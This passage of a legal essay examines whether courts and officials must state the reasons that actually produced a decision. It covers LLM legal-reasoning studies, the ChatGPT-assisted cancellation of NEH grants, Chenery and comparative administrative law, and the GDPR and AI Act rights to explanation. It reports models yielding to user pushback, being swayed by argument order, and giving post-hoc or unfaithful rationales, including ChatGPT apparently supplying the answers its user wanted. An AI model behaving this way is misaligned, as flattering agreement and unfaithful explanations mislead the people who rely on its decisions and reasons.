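A lawyer faced with an unhelpful precedent tries to distinguish it by finding a difference that justifies another outcome. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this skill on constructed cases from American trade secret law. Each case consisted of four factors, each favouring one side. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent won after taking security measures, and the current plaintiff took none. That is a distinction, but the current plaintiff can play it down if the defendant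 signed a non-disclosure agreement, which also shows an effort to keep the secret. A distinction counted as significant only if the lawyer could emphasise it and the opponent could not play it down.

The researchers gave six models 253 problems at each of three levels, and a conventional program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules. Every model scored 100% at listing the distinctions between two cases. The five models that reason before answering scored between 65% and 92% at judging whether a given distinction could be emphasised or played down, and between 11% and 34% at finding all the significant distinctions. The sixth model, a version of Qwen3 without a reasoning stage, got none of the problems right on this last task. Longer reasoning did not indicate a correct answer. On the middle task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) when it was wrong and 3,081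 when it was right. In one concise and orderly reasoning trace, another model missed a link between a factor and a legal issue and so wrongly called a distinction significant.

The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong. The models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The test also supplied the factors, whereas a judge has to extract both the factors and the ratio from pages of prose.

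Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, asked whether the better advocate wins regardless of the case. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates, and twenty model set-ups acted as judges in about 24,000 trials. In each trial, the judge model received the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, each advocate would win half the time if advocacy made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of the time.

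Suttle and Lillis stress that a judge must be open to persuasion, and better arguments should win more often, so these figures do not in themselves show a fault. The results on order are harder to defend. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The large commercial models were the steadiest, at 11% to 18%. The least steady was a small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning. It had looked the hardest to persuade in the main test, apparently because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

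Agreement with the user was another problem. The researchers had each model decide a case without arguments, then presented an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of cases when the prompt contained only the new argument, and in 55% to 66% when it also included the model's earlier decision, as it would in a conversation with a user who objects. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when its earlier decision was included. A judge who argues with a chatbot to test her draft may therefore get agreement instead of the objections she needs.

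Even if the order of the submissions decides a case, the model can write a judgment that answers the losing side's main arguments without revealing that that side would have won had it gone first. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that models occasionally named a winner who did not match the reasoning they had just written. A careful reader can catch this mismatch, but to discover the effect of order, someone has to run the case again with the order reversed.

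### Civil law and common law compared

| Requirement | Civil law judgments | Common law judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Facts, legal basis and answers to the pleas or arguments that could decide the case | Why the loser lost, including the choice between conflicting experts; an appeal court's reasons also supply a ratio |
| Actual grounds | Some codes refer to the reasons that "guided" the judge, but higher courts check the text and the file | English judges must record what was "critical", but appeal courts can infer reasons from the evidence |
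| Timing | Reasons often follow the result; German judges have five months to complete them | English judges can add reasons they already had in mind, but generally not new ones |
| Authorship | The court speaks as one body, usually without dissents | Appeal judges usually sign, and can concur or dissent |

Civil law and common law differ most clearly on precedent and authorship. Courts in neither tradition normally check whether the stated reasons caused the decision. Courts in both may send a case back solely because the reasons are defective, as in the German forfeiture case and *Flannery*, though in *GLAS* the Court of Appeal supplied the missing reasons itself.

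Judgments can vary more in content within the common law or civil law tradition than between the two. A reserved English judgment, which the judge writes after time for reflection, resembles a full German judgment more than it resembles an English jury's verdict. The German judgment is also closer to the reserved English one than to the single-sentence judgments that the French Court of Cassation issued until 2019. Authorship varies too, with the German Constitutional Court publishing dissents and the United States Supreme Court issuing some decisions unsigned. Lim and Akdemir compared common law courts with Chinese courts partly because they thought leading European courts shared too many constitutional commitments with the common law to provide a revealing contrast.

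## When must an official give the reasons that really led to the decision?

An American appeal court can uphold a judgment for a reason the trial judge never gave, much as the English Court of Appeal upheld the order in *GLAS*. But it can uphold a federal agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that this rule is also stricter than the one for legislation, because the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

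Administrative law therefore comes closer than the law on judgments to requiring decision-makers to give their real reasons. But most of its rules govern when officials give reasons and where they record them, and only a few let a court ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

### The Chenery rule

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, was supervising the reorganisation of Federal Water Service, a utility holding company. While the SEC considered the plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, which would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it approved a plan that required the managers to surrender these shares at cost plus 4% interest,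 while other shareholders could convert theirs. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

The Supreme Court started from the SEC's written opinion, which relied only on those principles. It found that none of the cases the SEC had cited stopped managers from buying shares merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument, that the agency knew from experience that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and have a strategic advantage in it. The Court accepted that the SEC could adopt stricter standards than the courts had, but the SEC had not done so in its order. The Court therefore would not uphold the order on that ground and sent the case back. Frankfurter (1943) wrote for the Court that an order can stand only if the record shows that the agency acted on grounds that can sustain it.

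The Court also explained why it treats agencies differently from lower courts. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, the appeal court can supply the right one, and sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the power to decide what was fair to investors. If judges filled in a missing policy judgment, they would be exercising discretion that belonged to the agency.

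After the managers won, the SEC "recast its rationale" and reached the same result, according to Murphy. This time the Supreme Court upheld it, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, the Court's second decision in the dispute. The SEC could change its reason, but only in a new decision of its own, not through its lawyers.

The Court applied this rule strictly in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the United States as children, on the ground that it was unlawful. A new secretary added policy reasons the following year. The Court disregarded them because she had presented them as an explanation of the 2017 decision. She could have relied on them if she had made a new decision.

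Chenery is therefore mainly a rule about when reasons must be given. If a similar rule applied to the Danish caseworker who cited a mild illness when the real reason was that the budget had run out, the court would review the reason about the illness, and the rule alone would not reveal the budget problem.

### A rational connection and a complete record

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerns the quality of an agency's stated reasons. The federal highway safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the order. It reasoned that most manufacturers would choose belts that passengers could detach, so the order might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that this did not explain why the agency had dropped the airbag requirement as well. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice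 made". Its explanation is inadequate if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or contradicts the agency's evidence.

This connection is logical, not causal. The withdrawal came soon after Ronald Reagan succeeded Jimmy Carter, and Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, thought the change of president had probably influenced the agency. He considered such a change a legitimate reason to reassess the costs and benefits. The majority examined whether the agency's evidence supported its conclusion, not whether the election had prompted the withdrawal.

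Courts make this check against the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on federal agencies, requires them to review "the whole record". An agency may not hand over only the documents that support its decision, so judges can sometimes see that a stated reason does not fit the record. But courts commonly allow agencies to leave out internal drafts and advice that would reveal their deliberations, so a judge might never see a note in which a colleague wrote "probably a refusal".

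### When courts look behind the stated reason

Courts will not normally question officials about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents' lawyers questioned him at trial about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court said that he should never have had to answer. It compared him with a judge, whom nobody may examine in this way about a judgment. (An earlier *Morgan* case dealt with the separate duty to consider the evidence in person.)

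*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) limited this protection. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. The statute allowed this only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, but he had made no formal findings. The lower courts relied on affidavits that the government had prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact rationalisations and ordered a review of the full record. If the record did not explain the decision, the trial court could require the officials to testify. But where officials made findings at the time, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the court can require their testimony.

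The Court went furthest in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The record and the evidence gathered in the lawsuit indicated that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had asked other departments to request it before the Department of Justice did. Chief Justice Roberts held that the evidence before Ross could support his choice. But the Court sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the only reason he gave "seems to have been contrived".

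In *Commerce*, the Court rejected a legally adequate explanation because it did not match how the decision had come about. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before set aside an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. The ruling is narrow, though. Roberts said that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because an official also had unstated ones, or because politics influenced the decision. The ruling also allowed a new decision based on a genuine reason, but the deadline for printing the census forms was close and the administration dropped the question.

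The caseworker's conduct would usually not be enough to show pretext under *Commerce*. If she thought the illness was mild and also welcomed the saving, her letter could mention only the illness. A challenger would need evidence that the illness was a pretext, and *Morgan* makes such evidence hard to obtain.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars and institutions. The grants were selected by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the Executive Office of the President charged with cutting spending. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) describes how the staff used ChatGPT.

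NEH employees had already rated the grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration opposed. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the employees had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to be under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and followed by an explanation. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, with the explanation that this would share "valuable cultural heritage". It also answered "Yes" for a study of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. Fox copied the explanations, under the heading "DEI Rationale", into the spreadsheets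 from which DOGE selected grants.

The format required ChatGPT to answer "Yes" or "No" before explaining, so each explanation was a post-hoc rationale. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had given the answers Fox seemed to want. Fox had asked for any connection at all, and a fluent model can find one for almost any humanities project.

The letters to grantees gave different reasons. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE had not found that individual grantees had broken their terms. DOGE staff drafted the letters and typed the signature of NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who had not known that Fox used ChatGPT. McDonald later agreed that some of the rationales identified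 no DEI component. Before the letters went out, he had asked DOGE to spare projects with such rationales, but Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused.

The plaintiffs learned about much of this only because McMahon enforced the rule that the government must produce the whole record. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that this record was "far from complete" and that the search for documents had not been in good faith. She also ordered the government to make four officials available for questioning under oath (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *The Authors Guild v. NEH*, 2026). The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. McMahon relied on *Commerce* for these orders, and wrote that without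 the missing material she could not determine whether the stated justifications reflected how the decisions were actually made.

Her final ruling of May 2026 held the mass termination unlawful on three grounds. It violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it penalised viewpoints and perceived links to the Biden administration. It violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment because it classified projects by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. It was also *ultra vires*, beyond the officials' legal powers, because no statute gave DOGE authority over the grants. She did not decide the APA claims because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had left it doubtful whether her court could hear those claims. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) had found an APA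 claim likely to succeed, but that finding rested on the constitutional violation and came before the evidence about ChatGPT.

The court therefore did not hold that relying on a chatbot is arbitrary under the APA or breaches Chenery, and it did not bar agencies from using one. Its clearest statement about AI concerns responsibility. The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox also testified that he agreed with several of the classifications. The court could attribute the reasons to the officials without determining what happened inside the model.

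The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, but must comply with the ruling in the meantime. Another federal judge, Sara Ellis in Chicago, commented on ChatGPT in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025). An immigration agent had asked it to write the narrative for a use-of-force report from a short description and some images. Ellis was assessing the evidence when she wrote in a footnote that this practice further undermined the agents' credibility. No American court appears to have decided whether an agency that adopts a chatbot's explanation has given adequate reasons of its own under the APA.

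### Does Chenery require faithful AI explanations?

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping argues that an agency's AI tool should ideally base its decisions on the evidence and explain them in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. Its explanations should also have "fidelity to the actual reasoning process the model followed". Ping derives this last condition from *Chenery*. If an agency may not defend its decision with reasons it came up with afterwards, a model should not produce a justification unconnected to how it reached its output.

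Ping concludes that prompting a model to write a chain of thought does not yet meet this standard. Models can generate support for an answer they were already likely to give, or start on one line of reasoning and switch at the end. Written steps can also make a false answer harder to detect, because they raise the model's confidence, and low confidence is a common warning sign. Ping thinks the biggest risk is that officials will trust such explanations too readily.

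Ping's argument too readily treats the model's grounds as the agency's. In *Chenery*, the Court asked on what basis the SEC had acted. A caseworker who studies the medical file has her own ground for the decision, like a judge who checks a draft before signing it, and *Morgan* would discourage a court from asking what first drew her attention to that ground. Ping's argument is much stronger when officials copy the output without reviewing it, because the model's text is then the only statement of the agency's ground. If that text does not reflect what produced the output, the agency cannot say why it made the decision.

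In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, the law professor Cary Coglianese sees almost nothing inherently unlawful in an agency's relying on a well-validated AI tool, even for policy decisions. The agency needs evidence that the tool works as intended and a record that supports the decision. It can compare the tool's results with human decisions or real outcomes for repeated tasks, but not for one-off policy choices. Coglianese reports that ChatGPT recommended lowering the American air quality standard for ozone from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The Environmental Protection Agency sets only one such standard, so it cannot measure how often ChatGPT gets that question right. It would still have to study the health evidence and compare the alternatives.

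This approach fits the cases better, because courts can apply it without knowing how the model works. It would also have exposed the problem with the humanities grants. Fox used ChatGPT on grants that NEH's own staff had marked as unrelated to DEI, so every "Yes" contradicted the staff's rating. Checking even a small sample would have shown him that either ChatGPT or the staff ratings were unreliable, or that the two used different definitions. Coglianese gives another example from DOGE, which used a language model to find health care contracts for veterans that did not directly support patient care. The model flagged contracts for critical safety equipment to be cancelled. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend following its output.

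However, even a tool validated as right in 98% of benefit cases may be wrong about this parent, and she could not learn from its success rate why she lost. The APA requires agencies to give a brief statement of the grounds when they deny a written application, and Coglianese does not suggest that validation could replace that statement.

### England, Canada and Australia

English officials have no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes impose one and fairness often requires it. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal limited the reasons they can add later. Westminster had refused to house a family who had left Greece, writing that it could not substantiate their account of harassment there. When the family went to court, a housing officer swore that he had assumed the account was true and had refused because they could reasonably have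 stayed in their home. The court quashed the refusal. Late evidence can clarify the original reasons and, in exceptional cases, correct or add to them, for instance where someone left out a word by mistake, but it should not contradict them.

The officer may well have been telling the truth. If so, the court judged the council on a reason that had not influenced him and disregarded one that had. A timing requirement can work against an actual-grounds requirement in this way. English courts accept this risk because they distrust reasons given late, as in the North Tyneside magistrates' case, and because applicants need to know the real case against them when they decide whether to sue. The duty of candour is another safeguard. It obliges public authorities to explain their decision-making fully and frankly once a judicial review is under way, so an authority that knowingly defended a false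 reason would breach it.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Canada v Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his certificate under an exception for children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Court restored his citizenship because the registrar had overlooked strong reasons to confine that exception to people with diplomatic immunity. It held that judges must begin with the reasons the official actually gave and may not supply better ones to uphold the decision. Canadian courts could previously consider reasons an official could have offered. Where officials have no duty to give reasons, judges can still use the record and the context to understand the decision. Under *Vavilov*, judges must review the official's reasoning as well as the outcome,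 but they find that reasoning in the text and the file, and the judgment sets out no test for insincere reasons.

Australia's High Court has described the duty most explicitly. *Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013) arose from a worker's claim for a neck injury. A panel of doctors had to answer medical questions for the court hearing the claim, and a statute in the state of Victoria required the panel to explain its opinion in writing. The High Court held that the panel had to set out "the actual path of reasoning" by which it reached that opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether it had made a legal error. The panel did not have to explain why it disagreed with other doctors, and the High Court found its short statement adequate.

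*Wingfoot* interprets one statute, and Australian common law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons. But the judgment's wording describes well what makes a decision-maker's account faithful, and faithfulness in this sense does not depend on length. A panel that reached its view by examining the worker's neck could say so briefly, but it would breach the duty if it relied on a colleague's remark and then wrote ten careful pages about the examination.

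A court can seldom prove this, but Australian courts can draw inferences from what a statement omits. In *Minister for Immigration v Yusuf* (2001), the High Court considered a statute that required a refugee tribunal to record its findings on the facts it thought material. If the tribunal left a matter out, a court could infer that the tribunal had not thought it material. This inference works because people usually write down what they thought important. An AI draft weakens the inference because the model can leave out a point that decided the case for the official.

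### Germany, France, Denmark and the EU

Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires reasons for written and electronic decisions. The authority must state the essential factual and legal grounds that "moved" it (*bewogen haben*), and where it has discretion, it should also state the considerations it proceeded from. This wording refers to the authority's actual grounds and is stronger than "guided" in section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure. An exception relevant to AI allows authorities to omit reasons when they issue many similar decisions, or issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment, if the circumstances of the individual case do not require them.

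Other provisions weaken the link between reasons and decision. Under section 45, an authority can supply missing reasons until the end of the last court hearing on the facts. Section 46 prevents a court from annulling a decision solely for a defect of form or procedure that obviously did not affect the outcome. Section 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure lets an authority add to its reasons for a discretionary decision during a lawsuit, but not exercise its discretion for the first time or replace all its original reasons.

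German courts also accept new grounds that already existed when the authority acted, provided they do not change the essence of the decision or impair the other side's defence. A ground can exist in this sense even if the official never thought of it. Where the law leaves the authority no choice, the court mainly asks whether the decision was right. If the statute denied compensation for mild illnesses and the child's illness was mild, the refusal would stand even if the caseworker had thought only of the budget.

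French authorities must give written reasons for specified kinds of unfavourable individual decisions. Article L. 211-5 of the code on relations between the public and the administration requires them to state the considerations of law and fact on which the decision is based. In *Hallal* (2004), however, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, allowed an authority to defend its decision in court on a new ground, provided that ground is based on the situation at the time of the decision. The other party must have a chance to respond, and the change must not deprive them of a procedural safeguard. The judge then asks whether the new ground could legally justify the decision and whether the authority would have made the same decision if it had relied on that ground from the start.

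The causal test in *Hallal* is therefore hypothetical. The new ground need not have influenced the decision, as long as it would have been enough to lead to it. *Chenery* would rule out this substitution for a discretionary decision. French courts look for the real reason mainly when a claimant alleges an improper motive. In *Barel* (1954), a minister barred several candidates from the competitive entrance exam for the national school of administration. They said he had done so because he thought they were communists. The Conseil d'État ordered him to produce the files, and when he did not, it accepted their account and annulled the decisions. Courts can also annul a decision for misuse of power (*détournement de pouvoir*), when an official used a power for something other than its legal purpose.

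Danish administrative lawyers take the duty to give reasons to require truthful reasons as well as legally sufficient ones. Under section 24 of the Public Administration Act, an authority must cite the legal rules it applied, give a short account of the important facts where necessary and, as far as it exercised discretion, state the main considerations that decided the matter. A letter that told the parent the illness was not serious would breach this duty if the budget was the real reason for the decision, even if the medical file supported the letter.

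Enforcement is harder, partly because internal working documents are usually exempt from the parent's right of access to the file. She might never learn of the colleague's note, although the Parliamentary Ombudsman can ask to see it. A decision can also stand despite defective reasons. Danish courts generally consider whether the defect could have affected the outcome, and an authority can often remedy the defect by issuing a fuller statement.

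Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". In *Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice asks for a clear and unequivocal account of the institution's reasoning. It treats this duty as formal, in the sense Hendrickx uses for judges. The EU courts are stricter than German or French courts on timing. An institution must in principle give its reasons with the decision, and cannot make up for missing reasons by giving them for the first time in court, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Elf Aquitaine* (2011). It can expand on reasons it has already given.

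Under Article 263 of the same treaty, the EU courts can also annul an act for misuse of powers. The claimant needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution acted wholly or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one. This test resembles the American test for contrived reasons and is similarly hard to satisfy. National authorities that apply EU law must often give reasons too, and data protection law adds separate rights when a decision is automated.

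Australian and Danish law most directly require officials to give the reasons that led to a decision. The clearest example of courts rejecting an adequate reason because it was not the real one comes from the United States.

| System | Actual grounds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts review the grounds in the record; they reject a contrived reason, but rarely question officials | No new justifications in court; the agency can make a fresh decision |
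| England | Authorities must be candid with the court; no general duty to give reasons | Late evidence can clarify reasons, but should not contradict them |
| Canada | Courts start from the reasons actually given; no specific test for sincerity | Courts may not write better reasons to save the result |
| Australia | Under the statute in *Wingfoot*, the "actual path of reasoning" | Depends on the statute that requires the reasons |
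| Germany | The grounds that "moved" the authority | Authorities can supply or supplement reasons during the court case, within limits |
| France | The considerations that form the basis of the decision; separate control of improper motives | Authorities can substitute a ground that would have led to the same decision |
| Denmark | Reasons must be truthful and state the decisive considerations | Authorities can often remedy defects with a fuller statement |
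| European Union | The reasons on which the act is based; separate control of misuse of powers | Reasons must in principle accompany the decision; institutions can expand on them, but not first supply them in court |

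## What must be explained when a decision is automated?

Administrative law requires officials to give reasons whether or not they used a computer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, adds rights that apply only to automated decisions. Private companies must also respect these rights, though they often don't otherwise owe a rejected customer any reasons.

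Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in a case about an Austrian phone contract.

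### The phone contract

A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

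In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, considered that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. CK sued again, in the Vienna Administrative Court.

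That court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court saw clear signs that CK had received false information. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her information showing very good credit standing, yet she had been denied a contract for €10 a month because of her actual profile. The court referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which answered in February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

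### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Under the main rule, in paragraph 58, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result. The word "actually" makes this an actual-grounds requirement. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting therefore fails if the company did not in fact weight the data equally, however sensible that account might sound. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding what led to it.

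CK must be able to understand which of her data the system used. Under paragraph 59, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula the expert wanted would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. The complexity of a system also does not excuse a company from explaining it.

Paragraph 62 suggests one way to do this. The Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet might say, for example, that she would have passed with the same record and a different address. CK could challenge that statement without the company having to publish its formula. The statement is a causal explanation, and the company can test it by rerunning the calculation with the other address. But this kind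 of explanation covers only the changes that someone thinks of trying, and it has to come from the system that made the decision. Counterfactuals from an "equal weighting" calculation would be worthless if the operator had received a score calculated in another way.

The Court then addressed the conflict between the good score and the refusal. If CK had never received the profile sent to the operator, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. But if the two results differed, paragraph 65 requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference and how it arrived at the actual result. CK does not have to show bad faith, whereas the challengers in the American census case needed extensive evidence of what the Secretary of Commerce had been trying to do.

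Paragraphs 74 to 76 deal with trade secrets. A company that considers information protected must hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

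The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision was based on the reasons given. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not answer this directly. It said that she can check whether her personal data are correct, but a company can use correct data and still misdescribe what it did with them. CK has a right to a true explanation, but she may need an authority or a judge to find out whether she has received one.

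### Handing over a reasoning trace

The judgment concerns credit scoring and does not discuss language models, but its rules cover any solely automated decision with significant effects. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide small credit applications, and a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. If the lender sends her the raw reasoning trace and it runs to twenty pages, it is too close to the description of every step that paragraph 59 rules out.

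A short trace could still fail under paragraph 58 because the lender must describe what the system actually applied, and the trace may omit the factor that decided the result. CK's "equal weighting" was also short and easy to read. Displaying a summary would shorten a long trace without making it more accurate.

The lender would do better to state which of the applicant's data went into the prompt, which lending criteria the instructions contained and what happened to the output. It can take all of this from its own records without interpreting the model. It could also state what change in her data would have led to a loan, but it would have to test this more than once on the same model, because a model can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

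The applicant may still be able to obtain the trace. If it comments on her income or reliability, it probably contains personal data, and her ordinary right of access would then apply to it, subject to other people's rights. A supervisory authority can also demand the information it needs for an investigation. However, the lender may not have the trace, since some providers return only a summary. The Court did not accept complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision, and having chosen a supplier that withholds the trace is unlikely to be a better excuse.

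### Decisions that a person signs

The GDPR right is much weaker once a person takes part in the decision. If the Danish caseworker signs the model's draft without considering it, the refusal probably still counts as solely automated, because European data protection authorities do not count token human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice went further and treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. But if the caseworker studies the medical file and treats the draft as one input among several, Article 22 probably does not apply.

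Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, takes on the basis of the system's output. The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The consolidated text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 86*.

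They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An ordinary statement of reasons might cover the main elements. The system's role is a separate and partly causal question, and to answer it the municipality would have to say whether the model ranked the parent's application, recommended a refusal or only drafted the letter, and what the caseworker did with the result.

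Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A litigant could therefore ask a court for an explanation. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the Commission's draft guidelines classify these systems by their intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. But providers can assess their own system as exempt if it poses no significant risk and, for instance, only performs a preparatory task. The supplier of a tool that drafts benefit letters would have an obvious incentive to claim this exemption. Systems that profile people do not qualify for it.

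BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet* also applies to Article 86, and that an explanation must help people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data. The first point is persuasive, because a person cannot contest a decision using a false account of the AI's role. The second goes beyond the wording of Article 86, which mentions neither data quality nor oversight. BEUC also notes that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already provide the explanation. The AI Act right therefore matters most for decisions in which a person had a real part.

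### When Article 86 takes effect

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but lists exceptions. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

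Article 86 can have almost no practical effect yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* dates the classification rules, including those for the administration of justice, to December 2027. Someone refused a benefit today could still argue that Article 86 applies, because it refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

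That reply does not overcome Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules start to apply, the AI Act binds its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This limit applies to the whole Act except its prohibitions, and it covers every high-risk system now in use. The better reading is therefore that Article 86 is in force but gives nobody an enforceable right to an explanation before 2 December 2027. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

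Some people will wait much longer. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model stay outside the rules as long as the design doesn't change. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, warns that an old hiring system might escape it "indefinitely". Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If the Danish municipality bought its tool in 2026 and never changed it, the parent might have to wait until then. A job applicant rejected with the help of an equally old private system might never get the right.

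The postponement does not affect the GDPR, so someone in CK's position can demand an explanation now. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as well, but Parliament was still considering them when Kowalski wrote in August 2026.

### French and Italian rules for public authorities

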